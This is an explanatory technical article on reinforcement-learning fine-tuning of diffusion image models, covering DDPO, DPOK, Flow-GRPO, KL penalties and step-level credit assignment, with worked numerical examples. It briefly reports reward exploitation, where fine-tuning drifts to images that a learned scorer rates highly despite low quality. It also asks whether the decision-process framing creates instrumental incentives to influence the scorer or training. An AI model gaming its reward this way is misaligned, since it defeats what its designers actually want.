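# Denoising as a Markov decision process: credit assignment and instrumental incentives in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion models

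## What are a diffusion model, a Markov decision process and reward fine-tuning?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 2 all work this way. Pretraining on captioned pictures produces a base model whose output resembles those pictures, but it does not directly make the output attractive or faithful to an unusual prompt. Researchers have therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such algorithm, DDPO, and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced a similar one. Both papers treat the removal of noise as a series of decisions and formalize it as a Markov decision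 process, a mathematical framework also used to describe robots and chess programs.

### Adding noise and removing it

Pretraining starts by spoiling pictures. Take a photograph x_0 and mix in a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each pixel value) to get x_1, then a little more to get x_2, and so on up to x_T, where nothing recognisable remains. Each step of this forward process shrinks the previous picture slightly and adds noise of variance β_t:

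q(x_t | x_(t-1)) = N( √(1 − β_t) · x_(t-1), β_t I )

Here N(m, vI) is a Gaussian with mean m and the same variance v in every coordinate. Nothing in the forward process needs learning. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used T = 1000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02; their set-up remains the standard formulation in the survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Because sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, one can also jump straight to any step:

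x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

where ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over the steps s = 1, ..., t. With the 2020 settings, the photograph enters x_500 at about 28% of its original strength and x_1000 at about 0.6%.

Generating an image means running this backwards. The sampler draws x_T from pure noise, then x_(T-1), and so on down to the finished image x_0. This sequence is the denoising chain, and every still noisy x_t in it is a latent. (Stable Diffusion runs the whole chain on a compressed encoding of the image and decodes it to pixels at the end, so "latent" has a second meaning there. Nothing below turns on it.) Each step is a draw from

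p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = N( μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I )

where c is the prompt and θ stands for the network's weights. The network supplies only the mean μ_θ. The variance σ_t² comes from a fixed schedule; when Ho and colleagues tried learning the variances as well, training became unstable and the samples got worse.

The route to the mean goes through a guess at the finished picture. Given x_t, the network estimates the noise in it, ε_θ(x_t, c, t), and subtracting that estimate gives a prediction of the clean image:

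x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ ) / √ᾱ_t

The mean μ_θ is then a weighted average of x̂_0 and x_t, and the sampler adds fresh noise of size σ_t. Every step, including the first, therefore has a complete prediction of the final image, though it may be poor. Ho and colleagues followed these predictions along the chain and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. They also sampled several images from the same latent, taken at various points in the chain. Images sampled from a latent close to x_0 differed only in fine detail, while those from a latent close to x_T shared little more than the broad layout. A latent determines only part of the final image, so it makes sense to ask how much any one step contributed.

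The amount of fresh noise added at each step is a free choice. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that one trained network can be used with a whole family of samplers. Each step adds together a scaled copy of x̂_0, a term pointing back towards x_t, and random noise of size σ_t. One setting of σ_t recovers the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ_t to zero removes all randomness after the first draw, so x_T alone determines the image for a given prompt. These samplers can also skip most of the steps, and the zero-noise version, DDIM, produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than Ho and colleagues' sampler.

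The choice of sampler matters for reinforcement learning because trial and error requires variation, and a deterministic sampler always produces the same image from the same x_T. Its steps also lack the probability density that the training method described below requires. Fan and colleagues keep the variance constant and train only the mean, which they note leaves a random policy that can explore. Each sampling step is one decision, so skipping steps can reduce the number of decisions per image far below the 1000 steps of pretraining. From here on, T is the number of steps the sampler actually takes.

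### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, an agent, which makes decisions, interacts with an environment, which is everything else (see the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

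Suppose the prompt is "a fox on a bicycle" and the sampler takes 50 steps. The state is the current latent, along with the prompt and the position in the chain. The action is the next, slightly cleaner latent. The transition is the rule that turns a state and an action into a new state. For a robot, physics supplies that rule and the result may be uncertain, but here the latent just drawn always becomes the current one. The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions in each state, is the Gaussian step, with its learned mean and fixed variance. An episode is one run of the chain, from drawing the noise to scoring the image.

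The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a scorer uses only the finished image and the prompt to give the image a score r(x_0, c), the terminal reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many texts discount later rewards by a factor γ, but Black and colleagues use the plain sum. If the fox picture scores 6.2 out of 10, the return is 6.2, whichever step the sum starts from.

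Reward and value are different things, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart. The textbook's example is chess. A program should get its reward for winning and none for taking pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. A captured queen still has value, because it makes winning likelier. The value function puts a number on this: V(x_t, c) is the expected terminal reward from a given latent under the current policy. Freeze the fox latent with 20 steps to go, finish it a thousand times, and average the scores. Say the average is 6.0. Now fix one particular next step as well, and finish the image a thousand times from there. If that average is 6.4, then 6.4 is (up to sampling error) the action value Q of the step. The advantage is the difference,

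A = Q − V

which appears in this form in, for instance, *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024). In the example it is 0.4: that step was better than what the policy does on average from the same latent.

A policy gradient is a way of changing θ so that the expected return goes up. For the denoising chain both 2023 papers use the identity

∇_θ E[ r(x_0, c) ] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ]

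with the sum running over t = 1, ..., T. In practice one generates a batch of images, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the steps actually taken become more probable, in proportion to the score. The Gaussian form makes this concrete. The logarithm of the step's probability is −‖x_(t-1) − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, so the adjustment moves the predicted mean towards whatever latent the sampler happened to draw, and moves it further when the final score was high. For a single fox this is mostly luck. Over many images the draws that made no difference cancel out, and those that helped add up. Implementers usually subtract an average score first, so that below-average images push the other way; this brings the weight on each step closer to an advantage.

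The scorer enters the formula only as a number. Nobody has to differentiate it, so any program that returns a score will do.

### From imitating pictures to raising a score

In pretraining, the correct output is known at every step because the training procedure adds the noise itself. It takes a picture from the dataset, picks a random timestep t, adds the corresponding amount of noise ε, and penalises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖². A network that does well on this generates images distributed roughly like the dataset, including its gaps. Black and colleagues observe that captions rarely mention file size, so users can't request a particular one in a prompt. Fan and colleagues report that models in 2023 also had trouble with more ordinary requests, such as combining several objects and getting colours and counts right.

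Reward fine-tuning starts from the base model and maximises the average of r(x_0, c) over a chosen set of prompts and the images the model makes for them. The model receives only a score at the end of the chain, with no correct image or correct steps for comparison. Fan and colleagues contrast this with supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own better samples, which teaches a model to "imitate" images it could already produce. The reinforcement-learning objective can lead to a quite different distribution of images, but they warn that with this freedom the model may overfit to the scorer and lose some of the skill it gained in pretraining.

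The usual guard is a penalty on the distance from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. In words: draw outcomes from P, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable P makes them than Q does. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Imagine a base model that answers a prompt with a photograph half the time and a watercolour half the time, and a fine-tuned model that gives a watercolour 90% of the time. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. With P and Q swapped it is about 0.51, so the order matters. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the formula collapses to ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²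 / (2σ²). Comparing two models at one denoising step therefore comes down to the distance between their predicted means.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the combined aim as maximising E[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p_base) over image distributions q, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is proportional to p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/α). If the base model produces two images equally often and one scores higher by α, ideal fine-tuning makes the higher-scoring image e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. Raising α reduces the influence of the score and keeps the model closer to where it started. DPOK uses a related penalty that sums divergences over the steps of the chain.

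### Where the score comes from

The scorers in the 2023 papers range from a file-size check to a pair of neural networks. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded images for compressing to a small JPEG file in one task and a large one in another. For visual appeal they used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings (vectors from a network trained to match images with text). It was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, so the predictor tends to give paintings higher scores.

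Human-preference models also take the prompt into account. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, an open-source model trained on many human assessments of images and their prompts. Vision-language models, which take an image and produce text about it, can replace some of this human labelling. Black and colleagues gave one such model, LLaVA, each image with the question "what is happening in this image?" and used BERTScore to measure how similar its answer was in meaning to the prompt. An image scores well if the answer includes the prompt's details, but a detail that LLaVA cannot recognise adds nothing to the score.

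Apart from file size, these rewards are learned approximations of what people want, so an image can score high without being good. Raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend is called reward exploitation. Uehara and colleagues warn of one form of this. When the scorer is learned from a fixed dataset, fine-tuning can drift to images that are unlike any in the data and that score high despite their low quality.

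### The question

van Otterlo and Wiering describe Markov decision processes as a fundamental formalism for decision-theoretic planning as well as for reinforcement learning. Planning in an environment tends to involve wanting things for the sake of other things. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns a reward for each can and none for recharging its battery, yet a good policy will still send it back to the charger, because a robot with a flat battery collects nothing. Uehara and colleagues put the word "decision" in quotation marks when they apply it to a denoising step. The notation is the same as the robot's all the same. Does borrowing it bring the incentives of such an agent, or does it only provide a way to spread credit for one final image over many steps?

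A latent in which the fox already has a recognisable outline may have instrumental value, meaning that it is worth reaching because it tends to lead to a high-scoring picture. An instrumental incentive outside the chain would be training pressure to influence something other than the latents and the image, such as the scorer, later episodes or the training process. The textbook formalism rules out much of this by assuming that the agent cannot arbitrarily change how reward is computed and that each episode starts independently of how the last one ended.

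## How do DDPO and DPOK turn denoising into a Markov decision process?

The idea of producing an image through a series of decisions is older than its use on diffusion models. Black and colleagues trace it to Philip Bachman and Doina Precup, whose 2015 paper *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* applied reinforcement learning to image generation. In early 2023 Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee used policy gradients to train diffusion models. Their reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, so a high score meant an image resembled the training data. According to Fan and colleagues, this produced realistic samples in few denoising steps on the fairly simple image sets CIFAR and CelebA.

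DDPO and DPOK both appeared in May 2023. They replaced the discriminator with an arbitrary scorer but kept much of the mathematics. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, follows Fan and Lee's derivation. DPOK, which also has Ying Fan as its lead author, modifies one of Fan and Lee's theorems to get its central lemma.

### The same image as one decision or as many

In the multi-step formulation, each denoising step is an action. Black and colleagues compare this with a one-step formulation, in which the model receives a prompt and outputs a whole image.

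| | Multi-step formulation | One-step formulation |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt c, the step number t and the latent x_t | the prompt c |
| Action | the next latent, x_(t-1) | the finished image, x_0 |
| Policy | one Gaussian denoising step | the distribution of finished images for that prompt |
| Start of the episode | a prompt, t = T, and x_T from pure noise | a prompt |
| Transition | x_(t-1) becomes the current latent and t drops by one | the episode ends |
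| Reward | r(x_0, c) for the action that produces x_0, zero for all others | r(x_0, c) |

An action is the entire next latent, an array of numbers, rather than an instruction such as "sharpen the fox's tail". That latent becomes the next state, so the environment supplies only the prompt, the initial noise and the final score.

The papers set up the process slightly differently. Fan and colleagues count steps forwards, so their time 0 corresponds to x_T, and they leave the step number out of the state. Black and colleagues attach the reward to "t = 0", although in their numbering the sampler produces x_0 with the action at t = 1. In both papers, the reward belongs to the last action of the chain.

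The two formulations have the same objective. For a given prompt, the expected return of the multi-step formulation is an average over whole chains:

E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t) ] = ∫ p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0 ... dx_T

The reward depends on x_0 alone, so one can integrate out x_1, ..., x_T. What remains is

∫ p_θ(x_0 | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0 = E[ r(x_0, c) ]

which is the expected reward of the one-step formulation. Averaging over prompts changes nothing. Two models that produce the same images equally often have the same expected reward in both formulations, even if their latents look nothing alike along the way.

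### A chain with two steps

A chain short enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. The example comes from none of the papers. It replaces images with single numbers, drops the prompt, and has two trainable weights, a and b:

x_2 is a draw from N(0, 1)

x_1 = x_2 + a + e_1

x_0 = x_1 + b + e_0

Here e_1 and e_0 are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The base model has a = b = 0, and the terminal reward is r = −(x_0 − 2)², so the ideal "image" is the number 2. (Nothing gets cleaner along this chain. It keeps only the decision structure of the real thing.)

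Adding up the steps gives x_0 = a + b + (x_2 + e_1 + e_0). The bracket has mean 0 and variance 3, so x_0 follows N(a + b, 3). The expected squared distance from 2 is the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, hence

E[r] = −( (a + b − 2)² + 3 )

The base model's average reward is −7. The highest possible average is −3, which the model reaches whenever a + b = 2. It can make the whole shift in the first step (a = 2, b = 0), divide it evenly (a = b = 1), or overshoot to an average of 5 and come back (a = 5, b = −3). All of these give the same distribution of x_0, so the reward determines the best sum a + b but not how to split it between the steps. In the one-step formulation, the policy is N(a + b, 3), which depends only on the sum.

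### Deriving the policy gradient

Training needs the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights θ. Fan and colleagues derive it, in their Lemma 4.1, by writing the image's probability as an integral over all the chains that could have produced it:

∇_θ ∫ p_θ(x_0 | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0

= ∇_θ ∫ p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0 ... dx_T

= ∫ p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) · ∇_θ log p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0 ... dx_T

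The last line moves the gradient inside the integral and uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p. Moving the gradient inside requires a regularity condition, and the lemma's condition is that p_θ · r and its gradient are continuous in θ.

The chain is Markov, so its probability factorises into the initial noise and the separate steps:

log p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T | c) = log p(x_T) + Σ_t log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

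The initial noise does not depend on θ and drops out when one takes the gradient. That leaves the identity from the previous section,

∇_θ E[ r(x_0, c) ] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ]

We can check the policy gradient on the two-step chain. The logarithm of the first step's probability is −(x_1 − x_2 − a)²/2 plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to a is x_1 − x_2 − a, which is e_1. So the policy gradient is the average of r · e_1 for a and the average of r · e_0 for b. At the base model, both averages equal 4. Differentiating the formula for E[r] directly gives −2(a + b − 2), which is also 4 when a = b = 0.

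A single episode can push a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose x_2 = 0.3, e_1 = 0.8 and e_0 = 0.5. Then x_0 = 1.6 and r = −0.16, which is much better than the base model's average of −7. Yet r · e_1 is −0.128, so this episode would push a down. Subtracting the base model's average raises the reward to 6.84, and the episode then contributes about +5.5 to a and +3.4 to b. Black and colleagues similarly normalise each new score for real images, using a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.

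If only the reward shaped fine-tuning, the split between a and b would depend on the starting point and the update rule. The exact derivatives for a and b are always equal, so plain gradient ascent keeps a − b constant. Starting from a = b = 0, it ends at a = b = 1, and starting from a = 3, b = −3, it ends at a = 4, b = −2. With finite batches, a − b also drifts at random, and the reward does not correct this drift.

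When the scorer is differentiable, one can instead backpropagate from the score through every denoising step. Fan and colleagues decided against this because a long chain requires a lot of memory and can make training unstable, which is a serious obstacle for high-resolution images.

### Why the steps have exact likelihoods and the image does not

The formula requires log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c), which can be computed exactly because each denoising step is Gaussian. The sampler has already recorded x_t and x_(t-1), the schedule gives the standard deviation σ_t, and the network gives the mean μ_θ.

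The one-step formulation would need log p_θ(x_0 | c), the log probability density of the whole image. A fox picture could have come from infinitely many chains, and its density is the integral over all of them. The integral is easy in the two-step example because each step only adds a constant. In a real model, each μ_θ is the output of a large neural network applied to the previous latent, and the integral has no known closed form. Black and colleagues note that reward-weighted regression, the method they pair with the one-step formulation, therefore has to use an approximation. They claim the multi-step formulation has an advantage because its policy is a simple Gaussian at every step. They don't need to assume that the latents matter for their own sake.

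The likelihood of a denoising step is exact only if it is computed for the sampler that drew the latents. Text-to-image samplers normally use classifier-free guidance, which mixes the network's noise estimate for the prompt with its estimate for no prompt. Black and colleagues found that training on the prompted estimate alone made performance deteriorate quickly after the first round, probably because each update upset the balance between the two estimates. They instead trained on the mixed estimate, using the same mixing weight as in sampling.

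### Reusing a batch of images

The policy gradient is an average over chains that the current weights generate. After one update the weights have changed, and the old chains no longer come from the right distribution. Generating and scoring images is expensive, so both papers reuse each batch for several updates and correct for the mismatch with importance sampling. The correction is the ratio

w_t = p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

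where p_old is the model that generated the batch. Each step's term in the gradient gets multiplied by its ratio, so a latent that the new model would draw more often counts for more. Black and colleagues took four updates from every 256 images this way, and found that it did slightly better than a single update per batch. Fan and colleagues took five gradient steps per round of sampling.

The correction is approximate. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the steps in the chain, because the earlier and later steps also come from the old model. In the two-step example, suppose updates have moved a and b from 0 to 0.1. The true slope for a is now 3.6, but the step-by-step correction gives 3.8 because it still uses the old b. The error is small here and grows as the new model moves away from the old one.

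To limit that movement both papers borrow clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. With A for the normalised score, PPO maximises

min( w_t · A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds w_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If an image scored well and the update has already made one of its steps more than ε more likely, that step stops contributing to the gradient. For a badly scoring image the same happens once a step has become more than ε less likely.

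Both papers set ε to 0.0001, which Black and colleagues note is very small by the standards of ordinary reinforcement learning. A short calculation, which is in neither paper, suggests why ε might have to be so small. If an update shifts a step's predicted mean by a vector Δ, the logarithm of w_t has a standard deviation of ‖Δ‖/σ_t across sampled latents. The length ‖Δ‖ combines the changes in every coordinate of the latent, so tiny changes in thousands of coordinates can together change the ratio substantially. With ε = 0.0001, clipping starts to take effect when ‖Δ‖ is about a ten-thousandth of σ_t. However, the next round of sampling resets p_old, so small shifts can accumulate into a large one.

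### What the 2023 experiments found

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps, so every episode had 50 actions. They trained only the denoising network and kept the text encoder and image decoder fixed. The file-size tasks used prompts from a list of 398 animals. The aesthetic task used 45 common animals, and the prompt-alignment task combined those 45 with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

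Rewarding small files removed backgrounds from the images and smoothed what was left, while rewarding large files added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. The aesthetic reward turned naturalistic pictures into drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score over 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. Effects also carried over to animals and household objects outside the training prompts, and the alignment model improved on a new activity, "taking an exam".

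In the alignment task, the base model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, because no attempt would have received a higher terminal reward than the others. The results improved because the model was also learning from prompts with easier animals.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ImageReward scorer, updating only a small set of added weights and penalizing movement away from the base model at each denoising step. In most experiments, they trained a separate model for each prompt, such as "A green colored rabbit" or "Four wolves in the park", on 20,000 generated images. Human raters preferred the results to those of supervised fine-tuning, both for image quality and for match with the prompt. For the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to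 generate images related to the whiskey brand. After fine-tuning, it generated flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Training on many prompts together raised average ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 MS-COCO captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 Drawbench prompts. Aesthetic scores barely changed (5.39 to 5.43 and 5.31 to 5.35, respectively). These runs also used a learned value function, so the gains cannot be attributed to the basic policy gradient alone.

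The scores come from the same reward model and prompts used in training, so they are a fair test of how well the reward was optimised but weak evidence of image quality. Fan and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the image people preferred in 74% of pairs for counting prompts and 65% for complex prompts written by users. The alternatives they tried did worse on both.

Black and colleagues later ran DDPO without a penalty for diverging from the base model on four of DPOK's single-prompt tasks, and reported higher scores on all four. They took the DPOK figures from the published paper and used different training settings, including training one model on all four prompts. The comparison shows that DDPO can reach high scores without the penalty, but it does not isolate the penalty's effect.

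### Flow-GRPO

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use flow matching. A flow-matching model also travels from noise to an image, but it learns from straight-line mixtures of the two,

x_s = (1 − s) · x_0 + s · ε

where s runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0, the direction from image to noise, and the sampler follows it backwards. Standard sampling is deterministic after the initial draw of noise, which poses the same problem for reinforcement learning as DDIM does.

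Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved it by converting the deterministic sampler into a stochastic one that should produce the same images equally often. A point on the straight line satisfies x_s + (1 − s) · v = ε, so the predicted velocity already contains an estimate of the noise, ε̂. For a step of size h the new sampler computes

x_(s−h) = x_s − h · ( v + (σ_s² / 2s) · ε̂ ) + σ_s · √h · ξ

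where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Setting σ_s to zero gives back the deterministic sampler. Otherwise, the step removes some extra estimated noise and adds random noise in its place. In the limit of tiny steps the two effects cancel, in the sense that the distribution of latents at each s stays the same. The step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and Liu and colleagues can reuse Black and colleagues' decision process unchanged.

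The "GRPO" in the name stands for group relative policy optimization, which came from the training of language models. It replaces a learned value function with a comparison inside a group. For each prompt the model generates G images (24 in these experiments), and image i gets the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every step in an image's chain receives that image's advantage. The rest of the method is PPO's clipped objective with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

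Liu and colleagues also shortened the chain during training, from the usual 40 steps to 10. Ten-step images from the stochastic sampler have visible colour drift and blurred detail, but their relative ranking within a group still provides a useful signal. Training ran more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

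The main results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check counts, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at placing objects in the right relative position improved most, from 24% to 99%. Accuracy at writing requested text on a sign rose from 59% to 92%.

GenEval's scripts produced the training prompts and its checker supplied the reward, so the 95% partly measures practice on the test format, although Liu and colleagues did remove duplicate prompts. Their generalisation tests give a better idea of what the model learned. Its accuracy on object types absent from training rose from 64% to 90%. After training on scenes with two to four objects, it correctly generated scenes with five or six 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose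 from 0.285 to 0.545, but the score for textures fell slightly.

### Training with noise and sampling without it

Users of a fine-tuned model generally want the deterministic sampler, which is faster and more consistent, but fine-tuning computes rewards only on images from the noisy sampler. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, studied the difference between the two samplers' average rewards, which they call the reward gap.

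For a perfectly trained base model there is no gap, since the noisy and noise-free samplers give the same distribution of images. This depends on the network's noise estimates matching the latents that the sampler actually visits. Fine-tuning can break the match, because its objective concerns the finished image and does not constrain the intermediate distributions, which is also why the split between a and b was left open. The two samplers may then give different distributions of images.

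Sheng and colleagues worked out some simple cases exactly. In one, much like the two-step example, the base model produces numbers from N(0, 1), the reward is −(x − 1)², and the gap shrinks towards zero as the noising process gets longer. For general networks, they prove an upper limit on the gap that grows with the amount of training noise and with how sharply the reward responds to changes in the image. The limit includes a constant that depends on the network, so it is more useful for judging how the gap scales than for predicting its size.

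They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, varying the noise level η, where η = 1 is the standard amount. After 200 training steps on ImageReward, the results were as follows.

| Training noise η | Score with the noise-free sampler | Score with the noisy sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The base model scored 0.32, so most of the improvement remained with noise-free sampling. Training with a little extra noise improved results with both samplers, but adding more made results worse.

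Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap consistently narrows during training, but their figures support this better for some scorers than for others. In a long training run on PickScore, another human-preference model, the ImageReward gap fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps. The PickScore gap started at 0.115, rose to 0.178 at step 800 and was still 0.090 at step 1,400. Soon afterwards the rewards collapsed and all the gaps widened sharply. Which sampler scores higher also varies. When the team trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which mixes noisy and noise-free steps in one chain, the noise-free sampler scored higher on ImageReward.

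### The method family in 2026

Work in 2026 still builds on this formulation. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) defines generation as a finite Markov decision process with the prompt, step and latent as its state, and treats Flow-GRPO and the similar DanceGRPO as the foundation of reinforcement learning for flow models. Among the successors it lists, Flow-CPS changes how the noise enters in order to remove visual artefacts, while others make training more efficient, assign credit more finely or enrich the reward. This is one group's account of its own field, but it suggests that researchers are still refining the 2023 set-up.

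AdaGRPO changes how training prompts are chosen. In a preliminary experiment, training on the prompts with the highest scores made performance much worse, and training on those with the lowest scores barely beat choosing at random. Prompts of medium difficulty helped most. The algorithm therefore generates one noise-free image for each of several candidate prompts and trains on the prompt whose score is closest to a running average of past scores. It also uses the running average to calculate advantages, because an image can beat the rest of a weak group and still be poor. The terminal reward still depends only on the finished image.

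## How does each denoising step get credit for the final image?

The terminal reward is a sparse reward, meaning that a whole episode receives only one number. DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step of a chain the same weight. If the fox on the bicycle scores well, training makes all 50 of its steps more probable, including any that spoiled the picture and that later steps repaired. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) criticizes Flow-GRPO for this and proposes step-level rewards to fix it. Other researchers keep the terminal reward as the only reward and try to better estimate what each step contributed to it.

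### Why uniform credit works on average

Consider the single step that turns x_t into x_(t-1). One can write the final score as a sum of three parts:

r = V(x_t) + [ V(x_(t-1)) − V(x_t) ] + [ r − V(x_(t-1)) ]

Because there is no reward before the final image, V(x_(t-1)) equals the step's action value Q, so the first bracket is the step's advantage. The second bracket comes from the randomness of all the later steps.

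Only the advantage carries information about the step. DDPO weights the step's gradient by the whole sum, but its gradient estimate is still correct on average because the contributions of the other two parts average to zero. Over many draws from the same latent x_t, ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) averages to zero, and so does its product with V(x_t), which is fixed for that latent. The luck of the later steps averages to zero for any given x_(t-1). An appendix to *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves the advantage-weighted form of the gradient for this same decision process. For a single image, however, neither contribution is zero, and in a 50-step chain the weight on each step includes the luck of the other 49.

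### The two-step chain again

In the two-step chain, x_1 = x_2 + a + e_1, x_0 = x_1 + b + e_0 and r = −(x_0 − 2)². At a = b = 0, the average reward is −7 and the true gradient is +4 for each weight. Suppose an episode with these weights has x_2 = 0, e_1 = 1 and e_0 = −0.5. The first step moves the sample to 1, halfway to the target of 2, and the second moves it back to 0.5, so the reward is −2.25.

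With −7 as the only baseline, both steps get the same weight, −2.25 + 7 = 4.75. Multiplying by each step's noise gives an update of +4.75 for a and −2.375 for b. The update to b has the wrong sign because the second step gets credit for the first step's good move.

A value function separates the credit for the two steps. At x_2, two draws of noise remain, so V(x_2) = −((x_2 − 2)² + 2), which is −6 here. At x_1, one draw remains, so V(x_1) = −((x_1 − 2)² + 1) = −2. The first step therefore has an advantage of −2 − (−6) = +4, and the second has −2.25 − (−2) = −0.25. The updates are +4 for a and +0.125 for b. The second step was slightly worse than average, so training moves b a little in the direction opposite to the noise drawn at that step.

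The update to a equals the true gradient in this episode only by coincidence. Over many episodes, both methods average exactly +4 for both a and b, and they differ only in how widely single episodes scatter around that average. The variances below are exact for a = b = 0 and come from a direct calculation, not from any of the papers.

| Weight on each step | Variance of the update to a | Variance of the update to b |
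|---|---|---|
| r | 183 | 183 |
| r + 7 | 106 | 106 |
| r − V(x_t) | 88 | 66 |
| V(x_(t-1)) − V(x_t), where V(x_0) = r | 54 | 66 |

Subtracting V(x_t) from the score removes random variation from earlier steps. Replacing the score with V(x_(t-1)) as well gives the full advantage, V(x_(t-1)) - V(x_t), which also removes random variation from later steps. Reducing the standard error for a to 1 takes 106 episodes with the single baseline and 54 with the full advantage.

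In practice, V is a network's estimate, and errors in V(x_(t-1)) matter more than errors in the baseline V(x_t). V(x_(t-1)) stands in for the real score, so its errors distort the gradient, and training will then favour latents whose value the network overestimates. Errors in the baseline only add variance, for the same reason that a correct baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

An accurate value function does not create a second goal besides the image, because the intermediate values cancel when the advantages are summed along the chain: 4 + (−0.25) = 3.75, which is r − V(x_2). If a step gets credit for a promising latent but the image turns out badly, the later steps receive the difference as negative advantages.

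### What the different steps decide

The steps in a real denoising chain are less alike than two identical additions. Ho and colleagues found that layout settles before detail, so although a bad layout and a smudged texture can both lower the score, the bad layout comes from earlier steps.

An experiment in the paper on B2-DiffuRL, a training method described below, measured how early the chain determines an image's match with its prompt. The experiment used 20-step chains, with 256 latents taken at each of several points. Each latent was finished in three different ways to see whether it led to both well-aligned and poorly aligned images. The share that did was 66% for x_20, which is pure noise, then 43% for x_14, 29% for x_10 and 8% for x_2. The outcome therefore becomes fixed gradually rather than at a single step. At x_14, more than half of the latents gave three images that were all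 well aligned or all poorly aligned, although three images will sometimes agree by chance.

Some of the late variation may come from the scorer. The same team made 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last of 20 steps. They could not tell the images in each pair apart by eye, yet the BERTScores often differed by more than 0.01, while fine-tuning raised the average BERTScore by only 0.01 to 0.03. With CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, nearly all the differences were below 0.01. When a scorer is as sensitive to invisible changes as BERTScore was here, even a perfect value function leaves a lot of noise in the last step's credit.

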